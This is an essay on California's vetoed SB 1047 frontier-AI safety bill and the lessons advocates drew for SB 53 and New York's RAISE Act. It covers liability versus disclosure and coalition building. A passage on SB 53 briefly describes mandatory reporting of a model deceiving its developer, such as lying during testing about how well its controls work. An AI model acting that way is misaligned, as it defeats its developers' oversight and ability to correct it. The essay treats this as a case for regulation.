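# Lessons AI Safety Advocates Drew from the Defeat of California's SB 1047

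## What SB 1047 proposed, who fought over it and why it was vetoed

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It addressed catastrophic risk, meaning the danger that an advanced model causes, or helps someone cause, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Congress had passed nothing comparable. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses of the California legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill's advocates disagreed about why they had lost, and what they did over the next two years depended a good deal on which explanation they believed.

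### What the bill required

The duties fell on developers of "covered models", which the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than 100 million dollars' worth of computing. The number of operations is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, but a developer can calculate it before training starts. People in the field call these leading-edge models frontier models. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, placed the bill's targets one step past the flagship systems of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The bill also applied to companies that further trained an existing covered model, if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more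 than 10 million dollars.

Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it would apply and when it would shut the model down. The company had to follow the protocol and publish it, minus trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. It also had to take reasonable care, the ordinary legal standard in negligence cases, to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and it could not release a model that did pose such a risk. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical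 infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere did not.

SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026 to check its compliance. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have protected employees and contractors from retaliation if they reported violations or serious dangers. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to identify their customers and find out whether they meant to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's annual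 updates to the computing threshold.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill's requirements in court. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders.

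These penalties made liability a major subject of the arguments that followed. Liability is a developer's legal responsibility to pay for, or face penalties for, harm that its model causes or enables. How much liability SB 1047 added is open to dispute. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, written for the legal site Lawfare, described the bill as imposing "a form of liability" on developers. Kohler and Klaus thought the change was smaller, because the common law of torts already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products do not hurt people, and the bill mainly spelled out what that care involves. The text gives some support to each reading. It would have given the state a new power to sue, including before any harm had occurred if the threat was imminent, while leaving the public's existing rights to sue unchanged.

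A transparency requirement obliges a developer to publish its safety plans and test results and to report incidents, without adding a new duty to pay for harm. SB 1047 contained both transparency and liability rules, and much of the later argument was about whether they should have been combined. The bill also said it would not apply where federal law preempted it, meaning where federal law overrode or barred state law on the same subject. In 2024 there was no federal statute on frontier models, which is partly why Brice (2024), in the Fortune report *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, thought the bill would have set a de facto national standard.

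### Supporters and opponents

In California, an organisation can formally sponsor a bill by proposing or backing it and working with the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk. Encode Justice is a youth organisation that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power. On the day of the veto, the three sponsors issued a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Supporters of the bill also included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped lay the foundations of modern AI, and Elon Musk.

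OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, well-known researchers such as Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, and several Democratic members of Congress from California. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, listed the bill among those it wanted legislators to reject. Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, eventually took a middle position, writing to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*.

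Wiener presented the bill as a response to existing dangers. He told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to cause harms such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon, and that the open question was whether large models would make this easier. Supporters added that the bill would only require most large developers to do the safety testing they had already promised, in commitments brokered by the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Opponents, as Kohler and Klaus summarise them, considered the catastrophic scenarios alarmist. They predicted that the bill would harm California's competitiveness and developers who build on openly released models, and they argued that national security was a federal matter. Some also complained that the bill did nothing about disinformation, discrimination or lost jobs.

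Wiener changed the bill substantially. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing an exemption for models that their developers judged safe and adding annual audits. By August, amendments had removed the bill's perjury penalties and added a reasonable care standard. Supporters believed these amendments had also addressed most of the concerns about open models.

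The legislature passed the bill by wide margins. The Senate first approved it on 21 May by 32 to 1. Two Assembly committees approved it in early summer by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1, according to the bill history kept by Plural Policy. The full Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. These figures are from the legislature's official history, reproduced by BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, and CalChamber (2024), which opposed the bill, recorded the same ones. Wiener's press releases on the California Senate website list the August votes as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9, perhaps because his office wrote them before the final tally.

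CalChamber's roll call of the May vote shows how little open opposition there was in the Senate at that stage. One senator, the Republican Shannon Grove, voted no, and two Republicans voted in favour. Six senators did not vote, which in California hinders a bill as much as a no does, because a bill needs a fixed number of ayes. In August nine senators voted no, but the bill still passed by more than three to one. The governor then vetoed it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, and the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that.

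### The veto

In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by the cost and amount of computation that went into them rather than by their actual risks. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not distinguish large systems that perform the most basic functions from systems that operate in high-risk settings, make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. He wanted a framework that was based on evidence about how AI systems were developing and could keep pace with them.

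Much of this is a fair description of the bill. The $100 million floor would have stayed in place even after 2027, when the state could begin to reset the computing threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less would have remained outside the law. The point about keeping pace is weaker, because the same provision called for a review of that threshold every year. The harms the bill addressed also do not depend much on the use a developer markets its model for, since someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask for it in an ordinary chat window.

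Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that there must be clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. As written, the message rules out neither a binding law nor a state law. In a separate announcement the same day, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom said he had enlisted leading experts to advise the state on safeguards. Their working group published a report the following year that helped shape California's next attempt at a law.

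Many of the bill's supporters did not believe that these were Newsom's real reasons. They pointed to the industry's lobbying, which Brice called intense, and some pointed to the governor's donors and to polls that favoured the bill. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) made the charge in its headline, which goes on to specify that the support was for "Accountability of Big Tech". Newsom's message also invites suspicion because his main objection was that the bill left out small models, whereas the companies had complained that it asked too much and would hurt small developers. A bill that fully met his objection would have reached further than the one he vetoed, and the same companies would probably not have welcomed it.

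That argument has limits. Critics had said for months that the bill neglected nearer problems in favour of distant ones, and Newsom expressed the same preference in his veto message, citing more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He may have held this view sincerely and also found it convenient. The message doesn't show which consideration weighed more with him, so the advocates who drew lessons from the veto mostly had to begin by guessing.

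### The people who drew the lessons

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for rules on AI mainly because they fear catastrophic harm from advanced systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund clearly fits this definition. On the day of the veto, its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the decision "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement that Wiener's office published on the California Senate website. Encode Justice fits less neatly, since its members also campaigned on more everyday harms from AI. Economic Security California Action fits less neatly still, since its veto statement focused on corporate accountability and CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would also have set in motion. Wiener and Anthropic don't fit neatly either, since Wiener was a legislator with many other causes and Anthropic was a company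 with a product to sell. The alliance behind SB 1047 was therefore a little wider than the safety community.

Some of the retrospectives that shaped the debate came from outside this circle. The analysts Kohler and Klaus advised proponents of regulation to be explicit about how far they would burden model development, to keep a mandatory baseline of transparency and diligence, and to treat audits as a way of working out what existing tort law requires. They thought the argument should move on from whether to impose liability to what standards would satisfy it. Opponents of the bill also wrote post-mortems, which advocates read and which contributed to the most widely adopted lesson.

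That lesson is to require disclosure and leave out liability, on the theory that liability for harm turned the industry and the governor against the bill. Other advocates concluded that the bill's support had been too narrow and that they needed a coalition with people who have other grievances against AI companies, such as unions and parents. Others thought the campaign had been too guarded about its deepest fear, human extinction, and should state it openly. And some decided that arguments had mattered less than power, so the movement needed money for campaigns, allies in office and voters who care about the issue.

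The four are not strictly rivals, and an organisation can act on more than one of them. They pull apart on three questions.

- Did the industry object to the terms of SB 1047, or would it have fought any binding rule? If the terms were the trouble, a milder bill should have met much less resistance.
- Should advocates win state laws first, or go directly to Congress, which can preempt whatever the states have done?
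- Do modest laws lead to stronger ones, or do they use up the political will that a stronger law would need?

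## The first lesson: require disclosure and leave liability out

Scott Wiener drew this lesson from the defeat of his own bill. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare released a few weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he called SB 1047 "a liability law" that exposed developers to liability if they skipped the required safety testing and something bad happened. "That didn't fly," he said, and so SB 53 became a transparency law. He had been blunter in July 2025, when he announced the text that turned SB 53 into a frontier AI bill. One of his social media messages about it ended with the words "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

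The veto message offers little direct support for Wiener's diagnosis. Newsom objected that the bill relied on a size threshold and did not account for how people use a model, and he asked for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors. The better evidence for it is what the bill's opponents attacked most and what they said they could accept.

### Why liability drew the fire

The California Chamber of Commerce put liability first on its list of unresolved faults. In CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the issue for its members, it claimed that SB 1047 placed "untenable liability risks" on developers and in effect ruled out open release of large models. The two complaints are connected because a company that releases an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can then download, retrain and run it. Dean Ball, a research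 fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and one of the bill's most persistent critics, explained the difficulty on another Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*. He said that OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to do, but Meta can't see what people do with their own copies of its models, and the possible uses are almost endless. A rule that makes the developer answer for harm its model "materially enabled" therefore burdens Meta much more. Ball had already argued, in Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, that the bill outlawed no open model existing at the time but would outlaw any future one near the frontier.

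He also thought that nobody knew what the bill's key terms meant. Courts have long experience deciding what reasonable care requires of a driver or a surgeon, but no one could say with confidence which tests show that a frontier model is safe to release, or how much help from a model counts as materially enabling an attack. Kevin Frazier, a law professor on the same podcast, agreed, and thought the ambiguity made the bill easy to criticize. Frazier added that Wiener had told him the language was not ambiguous at all.

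*Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, likened the bill's liability provisions to penalising car manufacturers for accidents. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since car manufacturers do pay when a defect causes the accident. The article also presents Newsom as agreeing with the critics, but the passage it quotes from his veto message is about where a system is deployed and doesn't mention liability.

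The perjury penalty was a small part of the original bill but caused disproportionate trouble. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047: What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* warned that developers could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency. Wiener replied that prosecutors would use the charge only in extreme cases of lying to the government. He removed the penalty in August 2024 but gained almost nothing, because CalChamber dismissed the change as affecting only the periphery of the bill. An advocate who accepts the first lesson would say that the clause should never have been included, since by August people were arguing about a largely imagined version of the bill. Wiener himself recalled that both supporters and opponents had attributed things to SB 1047 that were not in it.

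Accounts differ on whether Wiener could have fixed the terms earlier. Ball complained that Wiener and his allies showed little willingness to change core provisions until the very end. Wiener remembers publishing an outline in 2023, texting the link to investors and technology executives, and sending a draft to people who later opposed the bill. By his account, he heard very little back, and some of those who answered called the draft reasonable. Both accounts can be true, since both the critics' engagement and Wiener's concessions came late. Either way, a strategist would conclude that the next bill's terms should be tolerable before the bill becomes widely known.

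### Taking the bill apart

The day after the veto, Ball argued in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) that the bill had tried to do too much at once, and that only liability, of its major parts, had received serious public debate. He proposed asking separately whether frontier models should face audits, whether employees of the leading companies should have whistleblower protection, and whether those companies should meet some kind of transparency requirement. He bet that honest effort on any one of these questions would produce something sensible.

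On the podcast a few days later, he put transparency first. He argued that the fight over SB 1047 was fundamentally a disagreement about how fast AI capabilities would grow, and that the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta knew far more about this than anyone outside. Disclosure would narrow that gap, and legislators could write firmer rules once they knew what they were regulating. He preferred a federal law but thought a state could pass one too.

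Some of the bill's supporters had reason to be suspicious, since an opponent who advises them to start with the mildest part may want them to stop there. But Ball followed through. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) lists him among several opponents of SB 1047 who praised SB 53, along with Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and the Harvard researcher Ben Brooks.

Kohler and Klaus published their four lessons nine days after the veto, and they were more sympathetic to the bill than Ball was. They asked both proponents and opponents to be explicit, and wanted anyone against regulation to state how severe, likely and imminent they believe the harms are. They hoped to keep the compulsory baseline in what they called the bill's "trust but verify" approach, which leaves companies room to build and refine their models. They also wanted to keep the annual statement of compliance and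 the outside audits. Kohler and Klaus expected independent checks to help standards develop, whereas critics had objected that audits would commit a young field to best practices that did not yet exist.

The reminder that tort law already requires reasonable care did the most to make disclosure without liability a respectable position. Under tort law, companies decide privately how much care is enough, and courts may later rule that they were wrong. A bill that omits liability leaves tort law in place. Advocates could therefore give up SB 1047's liability provisions, its most hated part, without granting companies immunity.

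But the same article acknowledges that this concession also gives up the state's power to act against a company that refused to test an advanced model. Tort law generally applies only after someone has suffered harm.

### A report Newsom had asked for

After the veto, Newsom enlisted experts who formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. According to Wiener, two of the three had opposed his bill and the third was more sympathetic.

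Wiener planned SB 53 around the group's timetable. In early 2025 he introduced a short bill with the two parts of SB 1047 he considered least controversial, whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and said he would consider adding more when the group reported. Some safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or auditing duties, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0. The group published a draft report in March and the final version on 17 June, and in July Wiener rewrote the bill to match.

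The group recommended that developers disclose how they assess and reduce risks, that they report serious incidents, and that outside parties check their work. It wanted legislators to be able to revise both the numbers in a legal threshold and what the threshold measures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recounts one argument for disclosure, drawn from the history of tobacco. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. Frontier developers likewise know the most about their own models, and the group wanted policymakers and outside experts to see that information.

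MultiState was surprised by how closely these principles resembled the final version of SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted the same irony, but added that serious discussion of legal liability was missing. Newsom's experts had thus endorsed most of the bill he vetoed, but largely left aside liability, which Wiener had come to believe killed it.

That made a second bill much easier to sign. Its contents came from a report the governor had commissioned, which a prominent opponent of the first bill had helped to lead. The governor's staff also took part in drafting the bill. Adam Billen of Encode AI, the new name of the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047, testified for the bill in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters. He said the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, and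 addressed "good faith concerns about large developers". He also described the bill as the first that would hold companies to promises they had already made in public. Encode AI (2025) presented the July amendments as recommendations of the governor's working group and as a "trust-but-verify" approach.

The sponsors also changed slightly. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund was not among the sponsors of SB 53. The Secure AI Project, which also focuses on severe risks from advanced models, joined as a sponsor.

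Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, as the first lesson predicted. His signature suggests that the published objections to SB 1047 did not decide the veto, because SB 53 answers them only in part. MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* explains that Wiener met the governor's point about smaller developers by making every frontier developer publish a basic report on each new model. But the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the law still selects models by computing power, and it still takes no account of whether anyone uses them in a hospital or a power station.

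Most of the large developers lobbied against SB 53 too, so its milder terms did not win over the industry. Newsom may have signed it in 2025 because it left out liability, because of the experts' endorsement, or because his own staff helped write it, but a single signing isn't enough evidence to determine which.

### How two bills answered the critics

Alex Bores, a Democratic New York assemblymember with a computer science degree, began drafting the RAISE Act with the arguments over SB 1047 in mind. MIT Technology Review saw his unpublished draft in January 2025 and described it in an article reprinted as GovTech's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. Bores told the magazine that parts of the criticism of SB 1047 "were in good faith and could make improvements". Billen made a similar point, and the lesson depends on their shared assumption that critics meant their objections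 to particular clauses. If they did not, removing those clauses gains little.

The table sets the main criticisms against what the two bills did about them.

| Criticism of SB 1047 | SB 53 | Bores's RAISE draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| It made developers liable for harm | No new liability for harm; civil penalties for breaking the law's own rules | Fines for violations, and court action to halt unsafe development; GovTech lists no separate damages for harm |
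| It required a "kill switch" to shut a model down | No such duty; an Assembly committee proposed in July 2025 that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down | No such duty |
| It created a new oversight board | No board; the state Department of Technology recommends yearly updates to the law | No new government body |
| It threatened open models and start-ups | Heaviest duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | No kill switch, which critics had called impossible for open models; covers only models that cost over $100 million and 10^26 operations to train |
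| It carried perjury penalties (removed in August 2024) | A civil ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | GovTech lists no perjury penalty |

Wiener started with an almost empty bill and added what the working group had approved. Bores started from something close to SB 1047 and cut, so his draft kept much more of the original. It still required developers to write safety plans covering security, testing and the risk that someone strips out a model's safeguards after release, and it required third-party audits of those plans. New York's attorney general could fine a company and go to court to stop unsafe development. The draft also protected whistleblowers. It covered the same class of models as SB 1047 but raised the damage that counted as a critical harm from $500 million to $1 billion.

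Bores left a public computing cluster out of his draft of New York's RAISE Act, though hardly anyone had attacked the idea. Wiener kept the cluster, CalCompute, in every version of SB 53 because it was popular. The two men drew different lessons from the same critics. Bores thought the trouble with SB 1047 lay in new bureaucracy and in particular clauses that alarmed developers of open models, while Wiener thought it lay in the duty to prevent harm itself. Governor Hochul later insisted on rewriting the RAISE Act.

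Two features of SB 53 were more ambitious than the label "narrow" suggests. It has companies post a version of their safety plans on the internet, whereas the European Union's AI Act has them submit the plans privately to a government agency. Companies must also tell the state about certain cases in which a model deceives its own developer and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its controls are working. The press release calls this requirement a world first. It illustrates the case for disclosure, since no regulator or victim would learn of such an event any other way.

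### The case for keeping liability

Not everyone who wanted AI regulated accepted the trade. Jonathan Mehta Stein, a civil rights lawyer, and David Evan Harris, of the University of California, Berkeley, criticised the working group within a week of its final report. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, argued that SB 1047 had been modest by the standards of other industries, since it dealt only with the largest disasters. They feared that, because Newsom had endorsed a report that offered no guidance on liability, legislators might conclude that any future liability bill would meet the same end. They wrote, somewhat generously, that SB 1047 would have let injured people seek accountability, but the final text gave the new power to sue to the attorney general. Their prediction about legislators was reasonable, and Wiener had reached much the same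 conclusion by the end of July.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes about catastrophic risk, would go much further than SB 1047. He favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it took reasonable care. He argues that ordinary compensation does nothing to discourage the worst risks, because no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions, and after a bad enough disaster there might be no court to order payment. He would therefore have courts charge for those risks earlier, by awarding punitive damages on top of the victim's actual loss in cases where the harm was limited but something much worse could easily have happened. Developers would then have a financial reason to reduce the chance of catastrophe, and the state would not need to know which safety measures work best.

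That last advantage is a serious challenge to the disclosure strategy. Ball argued that transparency should come first because nobody yet knew what good rules look like. Liability is one of the few tools that work without that knowledge, because the company, which has the best information, decides what to do and bears the cost if it is wrong.

Defenders of disclosure answer that SB 1047 contained only a mild form of liability and was vetoed, so a bill modelled on Weil's proposal would have had even less chance with the same governor. They add that people can still sue for negligence, and that public safety plans may make this easier. Transformer suggests that the plans could help judges and juries decide what counts as an industry standard or as reasonable care. A plaintiff has to show that the developer fell short of what a careful developer would have done, and can use the published plans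 to compare the company's plan with its competitors' and its conduct with its own promises.

SB 1047 came close to writing this mechanism into statute. Ball said Anthropic's criticisms led to late amendments under which a company's care would be judged largely by how its published plan compared with those of its peers. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz even called the vetoed bill "centrally a transparency bill". SB 53 keeps the published plans but leaves ordinary courts to judge a company's care if a case reaches them.

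I think the legal answer is sound, but it works only if someone is hurt, finds out that a model was involved, and proves that the developer's carelessness was a cause. Stein and Harris expected the courts to take from a few years to more than a decade to settle how liability applies to AI. The prospect of lawsuits could also make safety plans worse, because a company whose lawyers expect a jury to read its plan has a reason to promise less in it.

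### What a published plan leaves out

The clearest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 is the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 text of SB 53 instead required developers to publish their reasons for releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk. The analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for safety plans and only required companies to explain whether and how they managed such risks.

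Alan Rozenshtein, one of the podcast's hosts, asked Wiener whether a company could comply by declaring that it had no safety policy, and Wiener agreed that it could. But he expected any frontier developer that admitted this to face a public backlash, and he thought that few or none would try it. He also expected disputes over companies that black out too much of their plans as trade secrets.

Letting companies have no policy may have a legal benefit. The US Supreme Court allows the government to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, under a doctrine that began with the Zauderer case in the 1980s, but companies can challenge other compulsory statements as violations of free speech. Rozenshtein suggested that SB 53 is easier to defend because a company only has to report what it has already done, even if it has done nothing. San Francisco had to repeal Wiener's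 law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks because it was losing in court, though his later law on corporate carbon emissions has fared better against the same kind of challenge. A disclosure law can still be vulnerable in court, and making it more demanding could increase the risk.

With no duty of care to enforce, the state also depends more on people inside the companies. California's ordinary whistleblower law protects employees who report violations of the law. Wiener pointed out that SB 53 also protects those who report a catastrophic danger when no law has been broken. This matters because a disclosure law leaves many dangerous practices legal. The Assembly committee proposed audits starting in 2030 as a second check, but the legislature removed them in September, and Transformer judged that enforcement had become more "trust" than "verify".

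SB 1047's penalties applied when a violation caused or threatened harm. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53's civil penalties are for violations of the act itself and that the act imposes no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. A developer could therefore publish a weak plan, follow it, report the resulting disaster to the state within 15 days and owe nothing under SB 53 for the damage. Victims would have to sue for negligence, as they could before the law existed.

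## The second lesson: build a coalition beyond the safety community

After the veto, Scott Wiener scaled back his demands, but some other supporters of SB 1047 wondered whether to ask for more, alongside people who had never worried much about AI causing a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how people can do the most good. Many safety advocates belong to that movement. Wiblin asked on X whether, now that a narrow bill had failed, people who fear extinction from AI should join a "popular front for an Omnibus AI Bill". Such a bill would have combined SB 1047 with rules to meet the concerns of unions, actors, AI ethics groups and campaigners against disinformation.

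Dean Ball quoted the question in Hyperdimensional the day after the veto and called the idea an "unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended it. Both had noticed that some supporters' posts sounded threatening. These supporters said that because the industry had fought a light-touch bill so hard, people who liked technology much less would write the next one.

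### Ball's warning and Alexander's answer

Ball thought AI safety could turn into a generic left-wing cause and that this "could even work", because the public was uneasy about AI and politicians were eager to regulate it.

He objected partly because he expected a broad alliance to push for rules on each use of AI, under which a business must file an assessment before it uses a system for anything important. Legislators define "important" so widely, he argued, that the duty reaches almost every firm, and companies that want contracts with California already have to document all their uses of generative AI. He also feared that the alliance would change the movement's character. Most safety advocates, in his experience, like science, dislike stagnation and distrust heavy state intervention, and he counted them as long-term friends of people like himself. A reader who commented on the post thought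 safety advocates would be outnumbered, because few people expect AI to destroy humanity, while many more dislike technology or capitalism, or work in a trade that AI threatens.

Alexander replied that allies do not need to agree on much. He pointed out that the United States fought the Nazis alongside some unsavoury socialists and remained capitalist and democratic. A year earlier, he would have told Ball not to worry because the left would never have accepted the safety community as partners. Coverage of the bill in two socialist magazines changed his mind. An article in Jacobin summed up the fight as "capitalism versus humanity". Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, wrote that he used to dismiss most claims about AI as hype and now found the technology powerful and frightening.

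Alexander thought safety advocates and the left had moved closer together. In 2010, a runaway superintelligence was the only AI risk anyone could foresee. By 2024, safety advocates also worried about bioterrorism, war between great powers and inequality, which socialists already had reasons to care about. The campaign had also weakened the suspicion, held by some on the left, that talk of AI doom was a roundabout way of advertising AI, because safety advocates were now fighting Google, Meta and OpenAI.

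The magazine articles are weaker evidence than they look, as Alexander admitted in a footnote. Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article, is an effective altruist himself. Jacobin's decision to publish him still counts for something, though favorable articles don't secure votes. After the veto, the magazine also ran *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), which blamed the veto on a pressure campaign by an industry that does not want to be liable for harm.

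Alexander finally argued that advocates should find out what Ball's side and the socialists would each offer, and take the better deal. He doubted that Ball's side could offer much. Wiener had already diluted SB 1047, and the industry had ignored the concessions, so Alexander wanted proof that a slightly weaker bill would win anyone over. SB 53 later won over a few opponents, including Ball, and also had the backing of California's main labour federation, although both men had written as if advocates would have to choose between the two groups.

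### What a wider coalition buys and what it costs

Advocates of a wide coalition expect it to bring votes. Safety advocates are few, and most legislators have never met one. A large union or a parents' organisation has members in many districts and can help or hurt legislators at election time, so they have a reason to listen to it whatever they think about AI.

Advocates also expect a broader coalition to supply more credible messengers. A bill about AI catastrophes can make people suspect that its backers have read too much science fiction, and support from a familiar organisation with no stake in the theory can ease that suspicion. The best messenger depends on the objection. Opponents had painted SB 1047 as the work of nanny-state Democrats, and Alexander was most excited about Elon Musk's endorsement because nobody could mistake Musk for one. *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin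 Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024), in The Verge, judged that Anthropic's letter made the best case on the merits. Wiener had won that letter by amending the bill to meet the company's complaints. Bringing in industry therefore usually means accepting weaker terms, while bringing in other campaigns usually means adding provisions to the bill.

Those extra terms are the main drawback of a broad coalition. If a bill includes its allies' demands, it also gains the opponents of every new clause, and a governor who dislikes one part may veto the whole. If it leaves the demands out, the allies have less reason to work for it. The message also becomes less clear, since a legislator who hears from actors about stolen voices and from scientists about engineered pandemics may reasonably wonder what the bill is for.

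Ball's worry about losing friends was partly out of date when he wrote it, because the campaign was already losing sympathetic technologists over SB 1047 itself before anyone had proposed an alliance with unions. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who co-directed the Center for Law and AI Risk, said on the Lawfare podcast that the bill had become a "litmus test". People who opposed it could not expect a warm welcome among safety advocates, whatever else they believed.

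### What the allies did for SB 1047

The bill began with little support outside the field. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill listed the three sponsors and about three dozen other supporters, most of them AI safety groups, start-ups and investors. The others included the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Latino Community Foundation and the state branch of Indivisible, a progressive campaign network. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was not listed.

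By the day of the veto, the coalition had expanded well beyond AI safety groups. In their joint statement, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action named as supporters SEIU, SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions. They also listed more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women, the family campaign group ParentsTogether and over 120 employees of leading AI companies. They said more than 4,000 people had called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill.

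SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Fund Her, a political committee that helps elect progressive women in California, wrote to Newsom after both houses had passed the bill and only his decision remained. They addressed him as someone they knew. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, praised his record on reproductive rights and equal pay and reminded him that women had voted for him because of it. She argued that the dangers experts warned of "would disproportionately fall on vulnerable groups, including women". Fund Her wrote of a "race to develop the first independent thinking AI". Both NOW and Fund Her compared unregulated AI to social media, which legislators had left alone until the damage was hard to undo.

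SAG-AFTRA brought fame and reach to the coalition and asked its 160,000 members to support the bill. Its letter described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons before raising the union's own grievances about deepfake pornography and the theft of performers' likenesses. On 24 September, five days before the veto, more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures published their own open letter (Los Angeles Times, *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI*, 2024). The Verge called it the first organised celebrity effort for AI rules that went beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests.

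Ball was scornful of these recruits. He wrote that Encode Justice had brought in over a hundred SAG-AFTRA members who knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they would support anything that "hurts AI". Alexander partly agreed. The union's letter to the governor struck him as the work of people willing to back almost any bill against AI, but he thought the later open letter showed a more specific interest in existential risk. He also pointed out that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt was a long-time effective altruist. A person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the open letter. Ball was probably right about some of the signatories and wrong about others.

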